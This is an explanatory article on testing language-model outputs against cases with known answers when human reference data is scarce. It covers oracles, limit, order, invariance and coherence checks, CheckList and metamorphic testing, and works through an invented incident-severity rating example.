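# Testing language model outputs against cases with known answers when human reference data is scarce

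## What is a known-answer test, and when is it needed?

A known-answer test is a test case for which someone has set the correct output, or a limit on it, before running the model. The answer comes from knowledge of the field, so the tester doesn't need a survey or a panel of raters. Some people use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and follow written instructions, to rate, label or estimate things. Known-answer tests are useful to them when they have few trusted human answers to compare the results with.

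That situation is common, partly because models can produce answers far more cheaply than people can. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares several kinds of annotator on the task of marking what a text praises or criticises. It reports that labelling one example costs about 41 pence with crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and no more than about a quarter of a US cent with a language model on the researchers' own machines. The gap is smaller with an expensive commercial model, which costs about 36 US cents per example. Still, anyone who can write a prompt can collect ten thousand ratings in a day without knowing how many of them are right.

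The obvious remedy is reference data, meaning human judgements or measured outcomes that people trust enough to score a model against. But Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) point out in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* that collecting it can cost about as much as the survey the model was supposed to replace. Teams are also unlikely to have it already. They used to assemble large sets of labelled examples to train a system, but with a ready-made model they can skip that work. Terragni (2026) observes in *From Untestable to Testable* that a team with no labelled data for training usually has none for testing either.

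### Why trusted answers run out

Sometimes few people are able to give the answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to assess model-written legal work on just 30 tasks. The lawyers produced about 1,500 scores against checklists and about 1,500 choices between pairs of documents. The team values their time, much of it donated, at roughly $48,500, or about $1,600 a task. The same problem arises in medicine, where *Metric Match* (2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist's labels, on tasks that can take several hours and leave plenty of room for disagreement.

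In other cases the outcome has not happened yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) presents a set of checks on forecasts about events that will not resolve until 2028. One can ask the model about past events instead, but this has two weaknesses, both acknowledged in the paper. The model's training data may include the outcome, and some kinds of question have no useful precedents. Before 2020, for example, someone testing forecasts about pandemics would have had few past events to use.

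Some quantities can never be observed directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an example. Suppose a tester wants to know whether counting the dots in a drawing test indicates "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. One patient counted no dots but received a high rating. Asked why, the psychiatrist says that the patient was rather easy-going but did lean over to straighten a desk blotter. The rating now looks no more trustworthy than the dot counting. No instrument measures rigidity directly, so the tester can only look for other indirect signs.

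These shortages can overlap. Lawyers are expensive, but the quality of a legal brief is also hard to observe even when lawyers are available. As Yang and colleagues note, a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favors its side. The type of shortage mainly affects how long a tester will depend on known answers. More money can relieve a shortage of experts, and the outcome of a forecast eventually becomes known. But when nobody can observe a quantity, the cases on which everyone already agrees may remain some of the best evidence available.

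### The oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides every test of a program into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and what software engineers call the test oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The paper's example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". This is correct because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. To pass the output, the oracle must have some source for the information that 1900 was not a leap year.

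Telling a right output from a wrong one is easy for leap years but hard for most real programs. The lack of a reliable way to do it is called the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978 and formally define an oracle as a partial function. It takes a record of what the tester put in and what came out, and returns true or false, but it may return no answer for some records. They contrast it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that covers every case and is always right, which nobody has except for trivial programs. A set of known-answer tests is an oracle that gives a verdict on only a handful of inputs.

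When ordinary software has no specification to test against, Barr and colleagues write, the last resort is a person who knows the domain and has informal expectations. Such an expectation, held before anyone has seen the model's answer, is a domain prior. Neumann and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, noting that even without human data on a particular task, the people who will rely on the output often know enough to say what some of it should look like.

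A known-answer test rests on something a person can state and defend, which may not be true when a second language model grades the first. Mughal and Bilal ask what one would point to if somebody challenged a verdict. If the grading model has no outside standard, one can point only to what it learned in training, and the two models may well have learned the same mistakes. In just over half of the 83 studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle reached its verdict without a specification.

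### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an industrial company has 40,000 incident reports and uses a language model to rate the severity of each from 0 to 100. Its safety officers have rated a few dozen by hand and did not agree very well. One report describes a printer that ran out of toner. A colleague changed the cartridge, and no work stopped. Another describes a tank explosion that killed fourteen workers and forced a town to evacuate.

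These two reports don't need a panel, because any safety officer would rate the toner report near 0 and the explosion report near 100 before seeing the model's ratings. The company can write these expectations down as limits, such as at most 10 for the toner report and at least 90 for the explosion report. If the model rates the toner report 45, something is wrong.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct output, and sound if every output it accepts is correct. Suppose the correct score for the toner report is between 0 and 3. A limit of 10 accepts every score in that range, so the oracle is complete on this input, but it also accepts a 9, so it is not sound. If the limit itself is correct, then, any output it rejects is wrong, but acceptance shows only that an output is not grossly wrong.

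The toner and the explosion are edge cases in the sense that they lie at the extremes of the range, where the right answer is clear. Neumann and colleagues mean this sort when they recommend that domain experts construct "targeted edge cases". Writers on AI also use the phrase in a nearly opposite sense. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "edge" for situations in which objectives conflict, legitimate stakeholders disagree, or the model lacks the information to answer responsibly. One of their examples is a security expert who asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities, where being helpful conflicts with being safe. A tester could learn a lot from such a request but could not write down the right answer in advance.

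A test case can have an answer that is clear to the tester and still be hard for the model. For example, 1900 was not a leap year, but a program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four gets this wrong.

The other reports in the company's files are target cases, the ones the company will use the model to score. Their right answers are mostly unknown. In one report, a worker slips on wet stairs and sprains a wrist. In another, a valve sticks, and an operator happens to notice before the pressure rises. The valve report could be scored 15 because nothing happened, or 70 because of what nearly happened. The company wanted a model because it has thousands of reports like these and no settled answers for them.

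### Where the idea comes from

The practice has at least three ancestors, and each had a slightly different job.

Programmers write unit tests, which run a small piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with a value the programmer has written down. They choose inputs that catch likely mistakes. In a leap-year program, for example, 1900 catches a missing rule for century years, and 2000 catches code that has that rule but lacks the exception for years divisible by 400. Ratings from a language model rarely have a single exact right value, so the severity example uses limits. Metamorphic testing, which also comes from software testing, compares the outputs for related inputs when no single right answer is available.

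People who pay for annotation mix gold items, which are questions with obvious answers, into the ordinary work. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) describes them as a common way for industry to measure workers' performance. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a good gold item should have a highly certain answer and look like the normal items.

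A simple model of an annotator in their paper shows why certainty about the answer matters. With probability θ the annotator is committed and judges the question; otherwise the annotator picks one of two answers at random. Let p be the chance that a committed annotator gives a particular answer. Then the chance of seeing that answer is θp + (1 − θ)/2. If the answer is certain, p is 1 and the expression becomes (1 + θ)/2, so a fully committed annotator is always right and a pure guesser is right half the time. If committed annotators split evenly, p is one half and so is the expression, whatever θ is, so the question can't be used to tell careless annotators from careful ones.

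The second requirement, resemblance to normal items, is harder to meet when a test reuses the same few gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes how workers learn to recognise and flag these repeated questions.

Neumann and colleagues used gold items with language models almost unchanged. Models rated a set of 160 claims for potential harm to particular groups while answering as a man or as a woman. The set includes claims such as "A circle is round," and men and women should not differ about how harmful that is. A person who fails such an item has probably stopped reading, but boredom does not explain a model's failure, so the tester has to look at the prompt, the rating scale or the model itself.

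The third ancestor is known-groups validation in psychology, which checks whether a measure of some quality separates groups already known to differ in it. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave checked by comparing church members with people who did not go to church. They did not want to measure attendance itself, but if the two groups had scored alike, there would have been serious reason to doubt the scale. Some later users choose groups at the extremes, as the severity example does. *Psychometric properties of modified MOS social support survey 5-item*, a study of a short questionnaire for older people in Iran, describes the two groups as extremely high and extremely low on the characteristic being measured.

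Dellesjö, Engström and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement* to test a scale they developed for rating how much nursing care a patient needs. They predicted that patients on a combined medicine and stroke ward would need more basic care than those on a cardiac ward, because cardiac patients tend to be younger and more mobile. They also predicted that two groups of stroke patients at different hospitals would not differ. With 500 ratings from each ward, both predictions held. The second prediction is a sensible addition because a scale that showed differences everywhere would also pass the first check.

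The gap between the medicine and stroke ward and the cardiac ward was less than half a standard deviation, so many individual patients must have scored against the pattern. Such exceptions are expected, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that a measure that matches the groups too closely is suspect, because real groups overlap. The toner report is a stricter test because the expectation applies to a single output, which leaves no room for overlap.

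### How it differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which people compare models and track progress. People usually take its score to measure something broader than those tasks. Ideally, the tasks would have what psychologists call content validity, which Cronbach and Meehl explain as defining a universe of items and sampling systematically within it. Benchmarks often fall short of this, and Terragni complains that the classic ones for language tasks rarely match the setting in which people use the model. The aim still makes sense, because a more representative sample would give a better estimate.

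Known-answer tests do not estimate a model's accuracy across the target cases. The tester picks a few cases because their answers are certain, and most of the target cases lack that certainty. If the company writes twenty such tests and the model passes them all, the company still can't conclude that the model is 100% accurate on the 40,000 reports, or even estimate its accuracy roughly, and adding another hundred reports like the toner one would not help.

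The two can overlap, because a benchmark can have known answers built into it. Yang and colleagues had no independent standard of legal quality for comparing grading methods, so they prompted a model to write each document at three intended levels of quality and tested which method recovered that order. Choosing between pairs of documents worked far better than scoring against a checklist, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.15 (1 would be perfect agreement). The known order is only as reliable as the prompting that produced it, though a lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and found the variation realistic.

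When plenty of reference data exists for cases like the target cases, it is better to score the model against that data directly. Known-answer tests are useful when the data is missing, or when someone still has to decide whether it is worth buying. Neumann and colleagues propose running their checks at this early stage and paying for large-scale human validation only if the model passes.

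## What kinds of prior knowledge can supply the right answer?

The company in the example has limits for two reports, but its safety officers know other things that could serve as tests. For example, they know that a broken hip is worse than a sprained wrist, and that the shift supervisor's name doesn't affect how bad a leak was. These facts don't determine the score for any report, but each rules out some combinations of scores that a model might produce.

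Here, f(x) is the model's score for report x. People's expectations about f fall into five kinds, listed below starting with the kind that specifies the right output most precisely.

### An exact answer

When the tester knows the correct output y for an input x, the test checks that f(x) = y. For example, every officer would agree that a supervisor's form that reads "no incidents today" should score 0.

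A natural zero like this often provides an exact answer. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, use one to check how language models handle planning problems. The model reads a word problem, such as how to deliver a batch of parcels with vans and trucks as cheaply as possible, and writes equations that a solver program can optimise. Nobody has the correct equations to compare them with, but a tester can set the number of parcels to zero, in which case the cheapest plan must cost exactly nothing. If the equations still give a cost above zero, they contain a mistake, perhaps a constant that doesn't belong there.

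Comparing an output with an exact answer reveals any error that changes the output on that input, but misses errors that don't affect it. For example, equations that double every cost still correctly give zero when there is nothing to deliver. Li and Hai note that doubling doesn't change which plan is cheapest, though it would mislead anyone who wanted to know the cost.

### A limit on the answer

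For most reports an officer can't defend a single number, but for some of them the officer can defend an upper or lower limit, f(x) ≤ u or f(x) ≥ l, such as the limits of 10 for the toner report and 90 for the explosion.

Prior knowledge can also set a limit when a necessary condition for an event is absent, because the probability of the event should then be near 0. Suppose someone asks a model how likely a man is to get appendicitis after having his appendix removed at age 20. Surgery occasionally leaves a stump that can still become inflamed, so the right answer is slightly above 0, and a test that required exactly 0 would reject it. A limit of 1% allows for the stump but still catches an answer that ignores the operation and gives the lifetime risk for men in general, which is several per cent.

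Limits catch gross errors, such as when a model reverses the scale or uses the wrong one, rating from 0 to 10 and giving the explosion a 9. They miss errors that stay within the limits. They also help little with middling reports, like the slip on the stairs, because nobody can set tight limits on those.

### An order

Order tests can check scores in the middle of the scale. In a directional test, x₂ differs from x₁ only in that one relevant factor has risen, so f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) should hold. The officers may disagree about whether the worker who slipped on the stairs and sprained a wrist deserves a 15 or a 35, but they will agree that the score should not be lower if the same worker had broken a hip in the same fall. A tester can make a pair like this from almost any report in the files.

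The hard part is changing only one factor. If the second version also mentions that an ambulance came within four minutes, an officer could justify a lower score because the emergency response looks better.

An order test detects a reversed scale or a model that reacts to the wrong part of the text, but not an error that keeps the reports in the right order. A model that scores every report 20 points too high still passes, as does one that halves every score. In general, if f passes a set of order tests, so does g(f(x)) for any function g that never decreases.

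### Invariance

If x′ differs from x only in an irrelevant detail, then f(x) and f(x′) should be equal, or at least within a small tolerance of each other. For example, the company could change the supervisor's name in the valve report and expect the same score. Men and women should rate some claims, such as that a circle is round, as equally harmless, so these claims also allow a test of this kind.

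Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, describe a tool that automates such tests, and give an example in which the irrelevant detail is spacing. They gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. They then asked which geological features glaciers form, and told the model to answer from the sentence alone or write "unknown". The sentence doesn't contain the answer, and the model wrote "unknown". After the tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". A tester could see that something had gone wrong without knowing which answer was right.

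Invariance tests are hard to pass by luck. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, a model that guessed at random would pass an order test about half the time (51 times in 101) but an exact invariance test only once in 101. However, invariance tests provide less information about the right answer, because they don't indicate even its direction. They also miss any error that both versions share. For example, a model that treats near misses as harmless will give the valve report a 5 whoever the supervisor was, and so pass the test despite its error.

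Invariance tests can sometimes reveal scale errors that order tests miss. Li and Hai planted errors in correct sets of equations by making one number ten times too large. Raising or lowering that number still moves the result in the right direction, so an order test does not detect the error. They also swapped all the figures for two interchangeable products, which should leave the total unchanged. Their tests caught 38.8% of these tenfold errors, nearly all through the swap.

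### Coherence between answers

The last kind of expectation links the answers to different questions. The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of A, because every case in which both happen is a case in which A happens. There is also a lower limit. If A has a probability of 80% and B of 70%, they must overlap at least half the time. Paleka and colleagues combine the two limits in one of their ten checks on forecasts:

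max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

A similar rule applies to averages. Suppose the company asks a model for the average severity of incidents on the day shift and on the night shift, and gets 20 and 30. The average for all incidents must then lie between 20 and 30, whatever share of them happens at night. If the model gives 35 for that average, at least one of its three answers is wrong, but the company can't tell which from this check alone.

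A tester can check a whole set of probabilities at once by treating them as betting odds. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which states that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. A combination that does guarantee a profit is called a Dutch book.

In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return the next day would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. If these probabilities set the prices, a bettor can buy a third of a unit of each narrow bet for about 0.261 in total and sell a third of a unit of the wide one for about 0.272. If the return lands in either range, the bettor collects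 a third of a unit and pays out the same amount; if it lands elsewhere, no bet pays out. The bettor keeps about 0.011 in both cases.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 such events, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. They also added irrelevant notes to the requests to GPT-OSS-120B, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most notes made its forecasts less coherent, by about a factor of ten in the worst cases. Chance variation explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. When they put all 14 questions in one request, the incoherence almost disappeared. A tester should therefore ask the questions separately if that is how people will use the model.

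Wrong answers pass a coherence test if they are consistent with one another. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. In their data, more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but making a model more coherent may not make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts improved on those checks, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy.

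### A model that always answers 50

A model that gave every report a 50, regardless of its content, would be useless but would pass a large share of the tests described so far.

| Expectation | Test | Result for a constant 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | "No incidents today" scores 0 | Fails |
| Limit | Toner report scores at most 10 | Fails |
| Limit | Explosion scores at least 90 | Fails |
| Order, non-strict | Broken hip scores no lower than sprained wrist | Passes |
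| Order, strict | Broken hip scores at least 5 points higher | Fails |
| Invariance | New supervisor's name, same score | Passes |
| Coherence | Overall average lies between the shift averages | Passes |

A model that answers 50 to everything passes every invariance test, such as a name swap, and every non-strict order test, however many the company writes. A real model is unlikely to do this, but one that keeps most of its scores between 45 and 55 would still pass many of these tests, because small changes in its scores stay within the tolerance.

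Checks on probabilities have the same weakness. Paleka and colleagues mention that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes three of their ten checks, but working through the formulas shows that it passes seven. It fails, for example, the check for conditional probability, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

The checks on conditional probability were also among the best predictors of accuracy. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between a forecaster's violations and its errors was 0.92 for the conditional probability rule and 0.60 for the rule that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. On a second set of questions, drawn from news articles, the correlations were 0.71 and −0.36. Checks that penalize hedging may be more informative, though the study compared only a small number of forecasters.

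The simplest remedy is to set two limits far apart, such as at most 10 in one case and at least 90 in another, because a constant answer cannot meet both. A strict order test also works, but the tester has to know how big the difference should be, and a wrong guess causes false alarms. Li and Hai give the example of an earlier tool that shrank a capacity in the equations to a thousandth of its value and raised an alarm if the result moved by less than 5%. The rule flagged 54.9% of 326 correct sets of equations. A correct set can fail it because, if the best plan leaves a depot closed, that depot's capacity can shrink to almost nothing without affecting the cost. Li and Hai's own tests, whose order tests are all non-strict, flagged none of the correct sets.

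The drawback was that their tests missed some errors. When they replaced a number from the word problem with a fixed value, the equations ignored any change to that number, so the order tests detected no error. For numbers that set a capacity or a requirement, their tests still caught 60.8% of these replacements, mostly by setting a quantity to zero or to a very large value, where the correct outcome was certain.

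### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), published before chatbots came into wide use, introduced CheckList, a method and tool that is the best-known early attempt to bring such expectations together for language software. CheckList gives the tester a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, and coping with typing errors, and whose columns are three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple examples with known labels, invariance tests change something that should not affect the output, and directional tests change something that should shift the output in a particular direction. The tester tries to fill as many cells as possible.

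Ribeiro and colleagues applied the grid to commercial services that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the percentage of cases that each service failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known label: "The company is Australian." is neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Known label: "The food is not poor." is not negative | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| Known label: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." is not negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
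| Invariance: replace one place name with another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Directional: add "You are lame."; must not become more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

These services date from 2019, so the figures don't measure current models. They still show why the types of test should be used together. Microsoft's service looks nearly perfect on the directional test, yet it got all the late negations wrong.

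The study also compared the grid with ordinary benchmark scores. Two research models were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but both failed simple negation tests. A benchmark sentence usually contains other clues to its sentiment, so a model can label it correctly without handling the negation.

To find out whether the method helps people, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 participants two hours to test a model that detected duplicate questions. A third worked unaided, a third received the list of capabilities, and a third received both the list and templates for producing many examples at once. On average, each unaided participant wrote 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, while each participant with both aids wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. Participants with only the list found 5.5, so most of the increase in bugs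 found came from reminding people what to look for.

These figures are rough because each group had only six people. The participants also wrote only tests with known labels, so the study doesn't show how useful the other two types are. In a separate session, the team behind Microsoft's service used the full method for about five hours and found many previously unknown bugs, even though it already tested the product extensively.

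### Metamorphic testing

The invariance and directional tests in CheckList came from metamorphic testing, which Terragni traces to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. Its basic unit is the metamorphic relation, which has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs are related by Rᵢ, the outputs must be related by Rₒ. For example, if a program squares two numbers and one is the negative of the other (Rᵢ), the outputs must be equal (Rₒ). Order, invariance and coherence fit this form, but an exact answer or a limit does not, because it concerns a single output.

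Once a tester has stated a metamorphic relation, a program can apply it to as many unlabelled texts as the company has. This has made metamorphic testing popular for language models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, found 93 studies that combine the two. Researchers test language models in 70 of these studies and use them for part of the testing in 34; some do both. Most of the growth in such studies came after 2024.

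Whether a relation is valid depends on the kind of output. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not affect a label of positive, neutral or negative. If the model gives a score instead, the second sentence may well deserve a higher one, and a correct model would then fail the invariance test. An order test is appropriate in that case.

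### The LLMORPH study

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers and built 36 of them into the LLMORPH tool. Their 561,267 test executions covered three models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2) and four datasets, one each for answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and identifying how two people or things are related.

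On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of the tests. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. All three models are old, so the rates matter less than the study's findings about the method.

Because the datasets came with labels, Cho and colleagues could check how often a model passed a metamorphic test even though its original answer was wrong. This happened in about 27% of all tests. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the test reported a violation, so the tests missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. Some of the missed answers may have been acceptable but worded differently from the label. That can't be the main explanation, because the share missed was even higher, at about 79%, in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which has only three possible answers. The tests also found problems that the labels missed.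 In 11% of cases, the original answer was right but the relation still failed, which often points to a wrong answer on the altered text.

The researchers also read 937 of the violations (967 according to the paper's results section). About 60% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, and their share varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

The most common cause was an edit that changed the input too much or, when the relation required a different answer, too little. For example, a relation that introduces spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, and a model that then gives a different answer has arguably done nothing wrong.

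Most of the other false alarms came from the way LLMORPH compared outputs. It used a small language model to score the similarity of two free-text answers and treated them as equivalent if the score was above 0.8. This often failed when one answer was "unknown" and the other said the same thing in more words, which accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In relation naming, 24% of the false alarms arose because two different answers were both right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

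Rerunning a failed test helps with only some false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine times. Of the false alarms that came from a bad edit to the input, 46% failed all ten runs, because the flawed input was the same each time. Of those that came from comparing outputs, at most 11% did. A repeated failure may therefore still be due to a fault in the test.

One response is to filter the edits before using them. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, keep an edited text only if a separate model judges that it and the original imply each other. A second check rejects edits that read unnaturally. They also target the words that most influence the tested model's answer. With this method, they found 2.3 times as many failures on edits that passed the filter as they did with simpler edits.

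But the filter is a model and can be wrong. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The judging model scores the pair 0.65 out of 1 for having the same meaning, though many readers would say the sentiment had flipped.

Li and Hai avoided false alarms on correct equations because they could prove each of their relations from the mathematics of optimisation. Nobody can prove that a paraphrase preserves the severity of an accident, but the company can choose edits that are unlikely to change it. Swapping one supervisor's name for another is about as safe as a text edit can be. Paraphrasing is riskier because a model might drop the valve report's clause about the operator who happened to notice, and that clause is the main reason to give the report a high score.

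## How is a set of known-answer tests built and run?

The company starts by listing what a severity rating should and should not depend on. Its officers agree that a rating should depend on deaths and injuries, how much material escaped, and how close the incident came to being much worse. It should not depend on people's names, the length of the report or how dramatically the author wrote it. The company can then write a limit test or an order test for each relevant factor, and an invariance test for each irrelevant one. A written list also reminds people what to look for, which is how one helped participants in the CheckList study.

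Some factors fit on neither list. If two officers think an injury to a visitor is worse than the same injury to an employee, and a third disagrees, the company has no expectation to test and should leave that factor out.

### Writing down the expectations

The officers should write each expectation before anyone sees a rating, because someone who has just seen the model give the toner report a 25 may decide that 25 is defensible. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a form for estimating the risk of cyberattacks that also suits this job. Experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that their range contains the true value. They also write down their reasons, and they answer alone before discussing the question as a group.

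Suppose three officers put the highest plausible score for the toner report at 4, 6 and 10. The company can use 10 as the limit, so that the test fails only ratings that all three consider too high. If one of them had answered 40, or had little confidence in the range, the report would not be an edge case, and the company should drop it.

The written reason helps when a test fails and someone has to decide whether the model or the expected answer is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for checking contracts whose expected answers came from reviewers' feedback. A program converted the feedback into labels, and it labelled a contract clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. In one case, the system correctly flagged that an agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the test counted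 this as an error. The reviewers' comments showed that the label was wrong.

The person who edits the prompt should not also write the expectations. For *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) designed the tasks, prompts and checks alone, and lists this as a possible source of bias. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) recommends deciding in advance who designs, runs and reviews the tests, and suggests dividing these jobs among developers, independent testers and experts in the field.

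### Building the cases

An easy way to make a pair that differs in one factor is to write a report with a gap in it and fill the gap in two ways. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned 48 writing tasks into templates with a gap for the required length. They filled the gap with every combination of 76 word counts and three relations ("at least", "at most" and "around") to make 10,944 prompts. The company needs far fewer pairs, so a second officer can read each pair and list every difference.

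The officers should write the reports themselves instead of copying published ones. A model may have read about a famous explosion and the official inquiry's verdict during training. It could then give the right score from memory, which would reveal little about how it rates unfamiliar reports. Commey recommends using private material, or material written after the model's training data ends, and checking whether the model can recite a test case word for word. Changing the names in a famous story may not be enough if it is still recognisable.

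For each idea, the officers write two different cases. They toss a coin to decide which goes into the working set and which into a held-back set that nobody who edits the prompt may see. This example has ten ideas, so each set contains ten tests.

### Running the tests

The test reports should go through the same process as ordinary reports, with the same prompt and form around the text. If the company sends reports to the model in batches of twenty, it should scatter the test reports among real ones. The model might confuse two reports in a batch, and sending a toner report on its own would not reveal that error.

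GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* gives a similar example. GitHub, which hosts software projects, used a model to judge whether a suspicious string in a program was a real password or key. When the surrounding code contained others, the model sometimes assessed the wrong string and gave a plausible explanation for its verdict. Tests with only one suspicious string each would have missed the problem.

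The company should run each test several times, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Commey notes that this can happen even when the user sets the model's randomness to zero. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the same 30 mathematics problems twice with an identical prompt. The model solved four the first time and three the second. If a model breaks a limit in 20% of runs, five independent runs have a 67% chance of revealing this, and ten have an 89% chance. *Promptomatix* (2025), which describes a tool for improving prompts, advises 10 to 20 runs.

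Before the first run, the company also decides what counts as a pass and how it will respond to a failure. GitHub wanted fewer false alarms but did not want to miss real passwords, so it set a limit in advance on how far the share of real passwords caught could fall. It ruled out any change that exceeded this limit, however many false alarms the change removed. Zhou warns that even well-designed tests may not influence practice unless an organisation links the results to actions, such as blocking a release.

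### A worked test set

In this example, the model rates every report five times. A test on a single report passes only if all five ratings meet the expectation. For a pair, the company compares the median ratings of the two versions. If one version should be rated higher, its median must be at least 5 points higher. If the change is irrelevant, the medians may differ by at most 3 points. The company will use the model only if every test on a single report passes and no more than one pair fails.

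All the ratings in this table are invented. For pairs, the table gives the two medians.

| Case | Expectation | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The form reads "no incidents today" | Exactly 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Pass |
| 2. A printer runs out of toner | At most 10 | 5, 5, 8, 5, 5 | Pass |
| 3. A tank explosion kills fourteen workers | At least 90 | 98, 97, 98, 98, 98 | Pass |
| 4. A planned fire drill: "Alarms screamed and staff fled the building" | At most 10 | 35, 40, 35, 30, 40 | Fail |
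| 5. A worker suffocates in a tank, reported in two flat sentences | At least 80 | 85, 82, 85, 78, 84 | Fail |
| 6. A fall on the stairs: sprained wrist, then broken hip | Hip at least 5 higher | 25, then 45 | Pass |
| 7. A solvent spill: 2 litres, then 200 litres | 200 litres at least 5 higher | 30, then 32 | Fail |
| 8. A stuck valve: an automatic cut-off works, then there is no cut-off and an operator happens to notice | Second version no lower | 20, then 20 | Pass |
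| 9. The stuck valve that an operator noticed: a new supervisor's name | Within 3 | 20, then 20 | Pass |
| 10. The same valve report: two added paragraphs about the weather and routine work | Within 3 | 20, then 34 | Fail |

The model failed two tests on single reports and two on pairs, so the company does not use it yet. It passed the first three cases, which are the most obvious ones to write, so the officers would have found nothing wrong if they had stopped there.

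The officers can use the failures to decide what to test next. In one run, the model rated the drill too high and the death too low, perhaps because its ratings depend on how dramatic the writing is. But it may instead have failed to account for the drill being planned. The officers can check by rewriting the drill report in flat prose and comparing the two ratings. Case 7 suggests that the model gives little weight to quantities, and case 10 suggests that it gives longer reports higher scores.

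Case 5 shows why the company fixed the rule in advance. Only one of the five ratings broke the limit, and only by 2 points, so somebody could argue that 78 is close enough or that the median of 84 is what matters. The officers may set a different limit for future runs and record why, but the result of this run should stand.

### Testing the checker with planted errors

A model may pass a test set because it is good or because the tests are too easy. To tell the difference, a tester can plant errors on purpose, as Li and Hai did in their equations, and see whether the tests catch them. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) wrote sixteen broken programs and ran its own tests on them. It also looked for tests that were too strict, and found two that required behaviour nobody had asked for.

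The company can do the same without running the model. It starts with a list of invented ratings that passes all ten tests, then introduces errors of various kinds. Reversing the scale or halving the ratings breaks the limits, as expected. But if the company changes the rating of every near miss to 0, all ten tests still pass, because the only near misses in the set are versions of the valve report, and the tests only compare these with one another. So the company needs a limit for at least one near miss. It could use a report in which a crane drops a two-tonne load where twelve people had been standing a minute earlier, if all the officers would rate this at 40 or more.

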